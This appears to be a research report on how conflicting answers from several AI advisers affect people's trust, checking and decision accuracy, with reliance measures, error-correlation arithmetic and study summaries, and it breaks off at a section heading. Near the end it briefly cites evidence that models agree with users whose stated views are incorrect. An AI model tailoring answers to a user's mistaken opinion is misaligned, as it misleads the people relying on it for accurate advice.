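# How disagreement between AI advisers affects human trust, vigilance and decision quality

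## Kinds of disagreement between AI advisers and how people's responses are measured

An AI adviser is a system that gives a person an answer or a recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. Many people now ask several such systems the same question and get answers that cannot all be true. Researchers study what these conflicts reveal about the right answer and how they affect people's trust in the advisers, how carefully people check, and the decisions they make. Much of the method comes from older psychological work on how people use advice from other people.

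In one case from 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots a neutrally worded question about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok said the clip showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it matched footage of a residential fire in Tel Aviv from October 2024, and gave a street name and the Israeli outlet that had first posted it. Both answers were wrong, but someone comparing them could infer only that at least one was.

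### Four kinds of inconsistency

AI systems seem to contradict each other often, at least on some topics. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) describes a test in which the startup Product.ai asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each. The company found a repeatable factual conflict on 86% of the questions. This figure needs some caution because Product.ai's business is checking product claims, so it benefits from doubts about chatbots. Repeating the questions was sensible, though, because a single system can also contradict itself between runs.

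A single AI can give conflicting answers to the same question. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 claims was true or false, repeating the identical question ten times. For several claims, they got five answers of "true" and five of "false". Mayo Clinic's *Can you trust AI for health advice?* warns that small differences in how people describe their symptoms can also completely change the answer.

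A single answer can also be inconsistent. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) discuss the possibility that a system may give a correct prediction with a faulty explanation, or a wrong prediction with a correct explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares a single fused recommendation with separate pieces of advice from each kind of input the system uses, which let people see when the pieces conflict.

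Finally, a system's answer may change over time, for instance after a model update. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its articles, some chatbots gave correct answers this time, often citing those articles, while others repeated the error. New material on the web probably explains the corrections better than an update does. Systems can also disagree because some have outdated information. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* asked three chatbots for the newest iPhone. ChatGPT and Gemini named the iPhone 18 Pro models and a new folding phone, while Claude still named the iPhone 17.

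From here on, "disagreement" means conflict between systems, the main subject of this report, and "inconsistency" covers all four kinds. Where nobody has tested disagreement itself, the report uses studies of the other three kinds as indirect evidence. This evidence is imperfect because someone who sees one chatbot contradict itself has reason to doubt that chatbot, while someone with two conflicting chatbots still has to work out which one to doubt.

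### Trust, reliance, vigilance and decision quality

Researchers usually define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation. They mostly measure it with ratings, for example by asking how much people agree with the statement "I think I can trust the AI."

Reliance is a behaviour, which researchers measure from the person's final decision. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the example of a bank adviser to distinguish trust from reliance. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, while another may generally trust the adviser but reject one recommendation. Schoeffer,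 Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated AI as poor at mathematics and prone to invention, but used it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also suggests that trust and reliance are only partly linked. People's trust correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation. The same analysis gives negative correlations within the separate experimental groups, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation, so that modest link may be less reliable than it looks.

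People also don't always rely more on an adviser that has been more accurate. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time in the early conversations. When participants never learned the correct answers, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48%.

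Vigilance is the effort a person puts into checking advice. Researchers measure it by the time people spend, the sources they open and the errors they catch. Low trust can prompt checking. One participant in *Show me the evidence* explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Vigilance is hard to observe outside the laboratory because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, records of conversations show what users type next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. If a user checks an answer in another tab, the record looks the same as if they had simply believed it.

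More checking may not produce better decisions either, since a person can read the sources and still choose the wrong answer. Researchers therefore need to measure decision quality separately, as how often the final decision is correct. Much of the personal and moral advice that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) considers concerns questions with no single correct answer. For such questions, researchers have to judge the outcome in some other way or study only which adviser people choose.

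Even reliance and decision quality can vary independently. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten yes-or-no decisions and an adviser that is right on seven. A person who always follows the adviser gets seven right, and one who always rejects it gets three. A person who follows it seven times gets all ten right if those are the seven good recommendations, but only four if they include all three bad ones.

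### The judge-advisor procedure

To see whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Most of them use a procedure from research on human advice, the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the person who decides. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, reviewed how far findings about human advisers carry over to AI. Many do, but people tend to hold past mistakes against an AI adviser more heavily than against a human one. The procedure has three steps:

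1. The participant reads a case and gives an answer, usually with a rating of confidence.
2. The participant sees the advice, often with an explanation.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may repeat the original one or change it.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used this design with 348 online workers in Japan. Each worker judged 50 cases of one type, for example whether a person described in a short profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw one AI adviser, and others saw a panel of three or five advisers that answered the same case one after another. After each piece of advice, workers had to pick out the features the adviser had highlighted, to show that they had read it. The advisers were decision trees, which are simple statistical models, and GPT-4o turned their reasons into sentences. Each adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). Participants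 working alone averaged 64%, so the advisers were only slightly more accurate than the people they advised.

Unless researchers record a person's answer before showing the advice, they cannot tell whether a final decision that matches the advice reflects persuasion or coincidence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance from the outcome when the person's first answer already agrees with the advice. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer. One drawback of this method is that people may cling to an answer once they have committed to it. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many real decisions, people form no independent answer before the AI's advice arrives. That objection matters here, since people often ask two chatbots a question because they have no answer of their own.

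One person cannot follow advisers that contradict each other, so researchers usually treat the majority's answer as the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba did so, and with yes-or-no questions and an odd number of advisers there is always a majority, whether the panel splits 2 to 1, 4 to 1 or 3 to 2. The rule is reasonable, since agreement among advisers is some evidence that they are right, and it suits a study of conformity, since people follow unanimous panels more than split ones. But the rule can miss a dissenter's influence. If a person answers "no", then sees two advisers answer "yes" and one "no", and keeps "no", the scoring treats this as self-reliance, even if the lone dissenter is the reason the person kept that answer.

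When two advisers disagree, there is no majority. A more useful measure in that case is discernment, which is how often a person picks the right adviser when one of the two is right.

### Scoring reliance: an example of 100 cases

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ.

- Relative AI reliance is the number of cases in which the person switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, divided by all cases in which the person began wrong and the advice was correct.
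- Relative self-reliance is the number of cases in which the person kept a right answer against wrong advice, divided by all cases in which the person began right and the advice was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person and an AI are both right in 50 and both wrong in 20. Only the AI is right in 20, and only the person is right in the remaining 10. Alone, the person would get 60 right and the AI 70. Two people, A and B, now face these same cases, and neither changes an answer that the AI has confirmed.

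| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (of 10) | 7 | 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Final answers that match the AI's (of 100) | 85 | 78 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 69 | 68 |

B never gives up a right answer for a wrong one, yet makes one more mistake than A. The number of correct decisions is 50 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance. When the person and the AI disagree, the AI is right twice as often, so a change in relative AI reliance affects accuracy twice as much as an equal change in relative self-reliance. A warning that made A behave like B would remove A's over-reliance but slightly lower accuracy. Neither A nor B beats the 70 correct decisions the AI makes alone, and Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term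 "appropriate reliance" for results better than either the person or the AI can achieve alone.

The row for matching answers shows why simple agreement is a poor measure. The person and the AI agreed in 70 of the 100 cases before any advice arrived, so a person who ignored the AI completely would still match it 70% of the time.

Published rates of over-reliance also depend on what researchers count. About half of the papers in Raees and Papangelis's review use an older scoring method that ignores the first answer, so the 20 cases where the first answer and the advice were both wrong also count as over-reliance. By that method, A accepted wrong advice in 23 of 30 cases. By Schemmer and colleagues' method, the same behaviour counts as over-reliance in 3 of 10 cases.

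Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual idea of appropriate reliance mixes up two faults: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it on the wrong occasions. Their method measures the loss from each fault separately. Suppose the cases hold enough clues for an ideal judge to see who is right in every conflict. That judge would switch 20 times and get 80 decisions right. A switched 15 times, 12 correctly and 3 wrongly, and got 11 fewer decisions right than the ideal judge. Fifteen perfectly chosen switches would have given 75 right decisions, so A lost 5 by switching too rarely and 6 by choosing the wrong times to switch. B switched only 8 times but always correctly, so all 12 of B's lost decisions came from switching too rarely, and training in spotting bad advice would not help B.

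In 2023, Küper, Lodde and colleagues had 223 dermatologists each classify 24 sets of skin images with AI advice whose correctness the researchers controlled (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025). When the doctors' first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 0.10. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, or 0.86. They therefore corrected 139 mistakes and introduced 82, a net gain of 57 in more than 5,000 decisions, which fits the reported improvement of about one percentage point.

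The two measures can also detect changes that trust ratings miss. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, using reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. Some participants also saw the words behind the AI's verdict highlighted. Relative AI reliance was 0.39 with the highlighting and 0.30 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly differed. Average trust was 4.4 out of 7 with the highlighting and 4.45 without it.

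Combined scores can also obscure how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with fused advice and 3.8 points with separated advice. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so the gain did not come from catching more of the AI's errors. Separating the advice into its parts, which lets people see a conflict, measurably reduced how often they overrode wrong advice.

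## What disagreement reveals about whether the advice is right

Judging whether people respond well to conflicting advice requires knowing how an ideal user would respond. That depends mainly on the advisers' accuracy and their error correlation, which is the extent to which they tend to be wrong on the same cases. The correlation matters because two advisers who agree may have made the same mistake.

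### Two equally accurate advisers

Suppose two advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right with probability p. Score an adviser 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right. If the errors were independent, both advisers would be wrong with probability (1−p)². When errors tend to coincide, this probability rises by the covariance of the two scores. Each score has variance p(1−p), and a correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, so an error correlation of r means a covariance of r·p(1−p). The chance that both are right rises by the same amount, and disagreement makes up the rest:

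- Both right: p² + r·p(1−p)
- Both wrong: (1−p)² + r·p(1−p)
- Disagree: 2p(1−p)(1−r)

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong advisers give the same answer, so disagreement exposes an adviser's error only if the other adviser is right. That happens on p(1−p)(1−r) of all questions, which is half the disagreements. Dividing by the adviser's error rate, 1−p, shows that disagreement exposes p(1−r) of that adviser's errors. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, derives a formula for models of unequal accuracy that reduces to this one when the accuracies are equal.

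| Accuracy (p) | Error correlation (r) | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Agreed answer is right | Share of errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 49% | 9% | 42% | 84% | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% | 75% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 99.7% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 92.6% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 97% | 47.5% |

If two advisers are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, agreement raises the chance that their answer is right from 70% to 84%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, agreement raises it only to 75%. The advisers also disagree half as often, which might reassure a user but only means that more of their errors coincide.

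At an accuracy of 0.95, which is closer to what strong current models achieve on many tasks, a correlation of 0.5 still leaves about half of each adviser's errors hidden by agreement. For accuracy p and correlation r, the hidden share is 1 − p(1−r), which approaches r as p approaches 1. Higher accuracy therefore reduces the number of errors, but a second adviser won't expose a much larger share of them unless the correlation also falls.

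In every row of the table, each adviser has a 50% chance of being right after a disagreement, because two equally accurate advisers are equally likely to have erred. An ideal user's confidence in a 95% accurate adviser would therefore fall from 95% to 50% after a disagreement but rise only to 97% after agreement. This makes disagreement a very good guide to what to check. Checking a 95% accurate adviser's answers at random finds an error about once in 20 checks, while checking only the answers that a second adviser contradicts finds one about once in two. If r is 0.5 and each check reveals the truth, a user who checks only the contradicted answers checks fewer than 5% of the questions and ends up right on 97.4%.

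### What a user can add by breaking ties

If a user who can't check the answers picks one of the two at random, their accuracy is p, so the second adviser doesn't improve accuracy. A user with some knowledge can do better by following the advisers when they agree and their own judgement when they don't. If the user is right with probability u, independently of the advisers, the final accuracy is p + D(u − ½), where D is the rate of disagreement.

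Suppose a user follows two independent advisers, each 70% accurate, when they agree and breaks the tie when they disagree. A user who is right 64% of the time alone, as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were, would then be right on 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.14, or about 76% of cases, which is better than either the user or an adviser alone. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 73%. With the same correlation and advisers that are each 95% accurate, breaking ties adds less than one percentage point because the advisers rarely disagree.

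The assumption that the user is independent is probably too generous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 language models classified texts that human coders had also classified. In the more reliable datasets, the models matched another human coder about 89% of the time on texts where two people agreed, and about 66% where those two disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that people disagreed about. So a user who is right 64% of the time overall may do worse when the advisers conflict. If the user is right in 55% of those cases, the 76% above drops to 72%.

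These results also suggest that disagreement can mean the question is ambiguous. In *FinGREAT*, Mehra, Routledge and colleagues (2026) had models match passages from company filings to 11 types of accounting relationship. One passage described spending funded by a share offering and a bond issue. The accounting experts who wrote the answer key accepted two labels for it. Claude Fable 5.1 chose one and Claude Opus 5.5 chose the other, so both were right.

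A user who has learned which of two advisers is more accurate can break ties between them well without knowing the subject. Ali shows that the gap in accuracy between two models equals the share of questions that only the better one gets right minus the share that only the worse one gets right. If one adviser is 95% accurate, the other is 85% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 14% of questions, then only the better adviser is right on 12% of questions and only the worse one on 2%. Always siding with the better adviser would therefore give the right answer in 12 of every 14 such cases.

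### How to read a split panel

When the advisers on a panel are independent and equally accurate, the probability that the majority is right depends only on the margin of the vote. Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time and the panel splits 3 to 2. The probability that the majority is right is proportional to 0.7³ × 0.3², and the probability that it is wrong is proportional to 0.3³ × 0.7². The ratio is 7 to 3, so the majority is right 70% of the time. Each dissenting vote cancels one majority vote, which leaves one vote, so a 2 to 1 split also gives 70%. A 4 to 1 split leaves three votes, so the odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and the majority is right 93% of the time, the same as for a unanimous panel of three.

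At this accuracy, a panel of five splits 3 to 2 on 44% of cases, and on those the majority is no more likely to be right than a single adviser. The larger panel is still worth having because of the other cases. Across all cases, the majority is right 84% of the time with five advisers and 78% with three.

This rule does not hold when advisers' errors are correlated. Suppose each adviser is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and half the questions are of each kind. Average accuracy is still 70%, and the error correlation is only about 0.19. But most 3 to 2 splits come from hard questions, because easy ones seldom divide the advisers so closely, and the majority in these splits is right just 55% of the time. A 2 to 1 majority is right 61% of the time and a 4 to 1 majority 76%. A narrow split therefore suggests that the question is hard, and the ideal user should trust the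 majority less than they would trust a typical adviser.

When advisers are usually wrong, the rule reverses, and agreement makes an answer less likely to be right. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If two independent advisers are each right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an answer they agree on is right only 16% of the time. The set is small and the questions unusual, but a user who asks about a widespread misconception could be in a similar position.

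### How often leading models disagree

Published rates of disagreement vary widely, partly because they count different things. In Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* (July 2026), five leading models with web search rated 997 recent claims from users of a fact-checking platform on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". On 63% of the claims, the models didn't all choose the same rating, but in nearly two-thirds of those cases the ratings were only one step apart, such as "True" and "Mostly True". They were at least two steps apart on 23% of all claims, and on 3% one model chose "True" and another "False". Agreement also depended on which models were compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 gave the same rating 76% of the time, while Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research did so only 49% of the time.

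Lenz Research had no answer key, so these figures don't show which model was right, but they do imply a minimum error rate. If two advisers give different answers to a share D of questions, and each question has one right answer, their average error rate is at least D/2. Gemini and Sonar differed on 51% of claims, so at least a quarter of their ratings would be wrong. This standard is strict because it counts an error even when the models differ only between "True" and "Mostly True", and the border between those ratings is subjective.

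The models' confidence partly predicted whether they would disagree. The five models' ratings of a claim were two or more steps apart in 3% of cases when all of them put their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, and in 54% when at least one put it at 6 or below. A single model's confidence was less useful, since the models gave a 9 or 10 to 76% of their answers.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared pairs of models that each scored above 60% on tests with an answer key. The pairs gave different answers to 16–38% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, and 17–32% on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Stronger models have less room to disagree, since two models that are each 95% accurate can differ on at most 10% of questions. In Mehra and colleagues' test from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were both 92.8% accurate, and exactly one was right on only 16 of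 483 passages (3.3%).

### How often one model contradicts itself

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, which had answered each question 50 times. The full gpt-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on GPQA, but only 46% of the time on AIME, a mathematics competition where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Today's more accurate models probably depart from their most common answer less often. The version of gpt-4.1 that Ding later retested dates from April 2025, and its most common answer was right on about half the GPQA questions, while Ali found that Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weight model, was right on 88% of a set from the same benchmark.

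A model that keeps repeating an answer isn't necessarily right. When gpt-4.1 gave the same GPQA answer in at least 80% of runs, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, the figure was 28% when it reasoned step by step. Asking the same model again is like consulting a second adviser who makes mostly the same errors as the first, so it exposes few of them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked each model every question 25 times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The most common answer changed between temperatures in only 2.9% of cases, and taking the majority answer did not consistently improve accuracy.

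Changing the task can shift answers much more. Mehra and colleagues had models find and label relevant passages in a filing, then had the models label the same passages separately. Gemma 4 31B changed its label on 22% of the passages and Microsoft's Phi 4 on 59%. Both models were more accurate the second time, so at least some of the changes corrected mistakes.

Contradictions seem rarer on everyday factual questions. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and reported clear failures of consistency in only "a handful" of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven systems on real patients, also found some changes between dates on difficult clinical cases.

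### How correlated the errors are

The table's r = 0.5 is in the middle of the range researchers have measured. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error correlation between pairs was 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. At these correlations, disagreement between two 95% accurate advisers would expose between 51% and 59% of each one's errors. Choosing models from different developers helped only a little. On the easier tests, the correlation was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.53 for pairs from the same developer, and on MMLU-Pro the difference was just 0.02.

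Mehra and colleagues' results imply a much higher correlation for two of the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made 35 errors, 27 of them on the same passages, which gives a correlation of about 0.75. Each model was right on only 8 of the 35 passages the other got wrong. On the passages where both were right or both were wrong, they were right 94.2% of the time, barely above the 92.8% for either model alone. This is a single task, though, and the models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Some of the shared errors may also come from ambiguous passages, since the experts who wrote the answer key didn't always agree.

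An even higher figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. These are errors in probabilities, so the figure can't be used directly in the formulas above. Part of the correlation may be unavoidable. If three forecasters all give an event a 60% chance, their errors are in the same direction whether or not it happens, even if 60% was the best possible forecast.

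More accurate models may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using over 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. The rate was higher for more accurate pairs, even after allowing for a shared developer. These models are now old, but the high correlation between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra fits this trend.

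If a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong advisers can also disagree with each other, as Grok and ChatGPT did over the Glasgow video. Suppose two 95% accurate advisers have an error correlation of 0.5 and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. They then disagree on 5.8% of questions, and both are wrong in 18% of those disagreements. The ideal user would consider a third answer before choosing between the two.

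Models can converge even more strongly on the same wrong answer in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *ClinEdge*, most of the seven systems picked the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, and six recommended the same operation for one patient who needed conservative care. *ClinEdge* consists of unusually hard cases, so its results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary practice.

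Overlapping training data is an obvious explanation for shared errors, but it may not be the only one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No option was correct, yet for some pairs of models, agreement beyond chance reached 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models must share some tendencies in how they choose. It is less clear how much these tendencies matter on real questions, since a model that can produce the right answer doesn't have to rely on them.

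### What correlation does to panels

A panel of k advisers whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to k / (1 + (k−1)r) independent advisers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation can't raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the share of advisers that are right. If each adviser is right with probability p, that variance never falls below r·p(1−p), however large the panel.

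Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed about the items, so some of the unanimous "errors" may be defensible readings.

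Even the average correlation between pairs of advisers can understate the risk that every member of a panel is wrong. Chen proves that panels with the same accuracies and pairwise correlations can differ in how often this happens. On a mathematics test, 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. That 5.2% was only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

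Following the majority can also be worse than following the best model. In the Colombian law test, the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The two best models in Ali's study scored 69.0% and 67.9% on a large science test, and giving their votes equal weight raised accuracy to 70.8%. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would have gained about seven percentage points over the better model.

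Most of the value in disagreement therefore depends on telling which answer is right, and Chen's results suggest that this is hard to automate. Chen tried four systems that predicted from the question alone which of the 15 models to use. The best captured 9% of the possible gain over always using the top model, a result that could easily be chance. One of the four, GPT-5-mini, had a short description of each model's strengths and picked the top model for every question. A person with two conflicting answers has more information than these systems did, because they can compare the reasons and check the sources.

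## How disagreement changes trust in AI advisers

When AI advisers disagree, a person may change their opinion of the advisers before checking any of the answers. The person may decide that none of them is competent, give more credit to the one that shares their view, or blame one and keep trusting the rest.

Separating trust in an answer from trust in the adviser that gave it helps in judging whether such a reaction is warranted. When two equally accurate advisers disagree, a user should trust both answers much less. Trust in the advisers should fall only if the user learns something new about them from the disagreement. Someone who knows from long experience that both are 95% accurate expects them to disagree occasionally, and has little reason to trust either less on the next question.

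### Doubting every adviser

Research on human advice gives a good reason to treat agreement as a sign of competence. Accurate advisers tend to agree because they reach the same correct answer, while advisers who make separate mistakes tend to disagree. According to a formula in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), two independent judges with accuracies a and b agree on ab + (1−a)(1−b) of yes-or-no questions.

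A new user who trusts two chatbots less after seeing them disagree is reacting sensibly. Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that both are 95% accurate or that both are 70% accurate, and so expects each to be right on 82.5% of questions. If their errors are independent, the weaker pair would disagree on 42% of yes-or-no questions and the stronger pair on 9.5%. After one disagreement, the user should put the chance of having the weaker pair at 82% and expect each chatbot to be right on about 75% of questions. One agreement would raise the expected accuracy from 82.5% to only about 85%.

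Taking disagreement as a sign of incompetence makes less sense with a larger panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that adding advisers makes disagreement more frequent even as the majority becomes more reliable. With five independent advisers that are each 95% accurate, at least one dissents on 23% of questions, compared with 9.5% for two, but the majority is right 99.9% of the time. A user who took every dissent as a sign of incompetence would trust the five advisers less than the two, even though the larger panel is more reliable.

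Experiments with AI advisers only partly support this reaction. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants how confident they were in their own decisions before and after advice. When three advisers were unanimous, average confidence rose by 0.40 to 0.51 points, depending on the type of case. When they split, it fell by 0.21 to 0.23 points. The fall is hard to justify if the advisers' errors were independent, because a 2 to 1 majority would then have been right more often than participants were alone. Split cases may have been harder than average, though, which would make some loss of confidence reasonable. People can also lose confidence in their own decisions without thinking worse of the advisers.

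In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people were more likely to follow an AI's advice when they could see that its parts agreed, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions, even though the conflicts contained useful information about the AI's errors. The interface didn't explain what a conflict meant, so participants may have noticed it without knowing how to respond. They may also have considered one of the two kinds of input less relevant.

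### Losing trust in a chatbot whose style varies

People have rated AI lower after reading inconsistent passages, and they may also lose trust when only the style of a chatbot's replies varies. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy, 2026), 31 graduate students answered 16 verbal reasoning questions with help from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers were sending them scripted replies in four styles: short bullet points with emoji, explanations several paragraphs long, lists that put the most relevant point last, and vague hints without a definite answer.

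Students who noticed more inconsistency reported a greater effect on their trust (a correlation of 0.62) and more harm to their learning (0.50). Neither rating was reliably correlated with how many questions they got right (0.13 for the effect on trust and −0.21 for the harm to learning).

The link between inconsistency and trust is partly built into the survey, which asked, "Did inconsistencies in the AI's responses affect your trust in the information provided?" A student who had noticed no inconsistencies would have been unlikely to answer "a great deal". The accuracy result is also weaker than it sounds, because with 31 people a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. Every student saw all four styles, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done with a consistent chatbot.

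Some of the lost trust was probably unwarranted, since the length of a reply or the order of a list is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. But students had good reason to trust the vague hints less, at least for help with the immediate question. Of 29 students who identified what had hurt their comprehension, 72% chose ambiguous replies and 86% chose unstructured ones, while only 48% chose inconsistency.

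### Crediting the adviser that agrees

People can also judge advisers by comparing the advice with their own opinions. *The role of decision confidence* proposes that they give this comparison more weight when they are surer of their own answer. Someone who is certain can infer that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, but someone who is guessing learns much less from disagreement. In the paper's first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and heard advice from four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice. Half of the participants never learned the correct answers, yet they still valued the more accurate advisers.

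*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) extended this work to how people choose advisers. In nine experiments, 360 people got to know two programmed advisers one at a time, then chose which to hear from on each new question. One task used the dots, and the other asked about the dates of historical events. Only some people doing the dates task found out the correct answers as they went.

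| What distinguished the two advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One was more accurate | 57% chose the accurate one | 45% (no clear preference) | 67% |
| One agreed with the participant more often | 61% chose the agreeing one | 63% | 52% (no clear preference) |
| One was accurate, the other agreeable | 46% chose the agreeing one (no clear preference) | 51% (no clear preference) | 17% |

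The percentages are average shares of choices. Without feedback, people favoured the adviser that more often agreed with them, even in the dots task, where the two advisers were equally accurate. With feedback, that preference was no longer detectable, but the change from 63% to 52% could be chance. The last row is better evidence that feedback matters, because people who had learned the correct answers chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

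The formula for agreement explains why people without feedback may struggle to spot the better adviser. If a person's own accuracy is a, the difference in how often two advisers agree with that person is only (2a−1) times the difference in the advisers' accuracy. In the dots task, participants were right 71% of the time and the advisers 80% and 60%, so the better adviser agreed with them on about five more of the 60 practice questions. In the dates task, participants were right only 59% of the time and had 15 practice questions with each adviser. The better adviser's advantage there was about half an agreement, which gave participants almost no evidence of which adviser was better.

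When two equally accurate chatbots disagree, a user who trusts the one that shares their view is using their own judgement to break the tie. This is reasonable if the user does better than guessing on such questions. The reasoning fails when the user and the chatbot relied on the same mistaken source, or when the chatbot adapts its answer to the user. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that models can agree with users whose stated views are incorrect. A user who tells only one chatbot their opinion could easily end up trusting the wrong one.

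It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI, partly because Jaquiery and Yeung's participants never saw the two advisers answer the same question. The review by Baines and colleagues offers some support, as it found that people use advice from both humans and AI more when they see the adviser as similar to themselves.

### Choosing among advisers with different decisions or reasons

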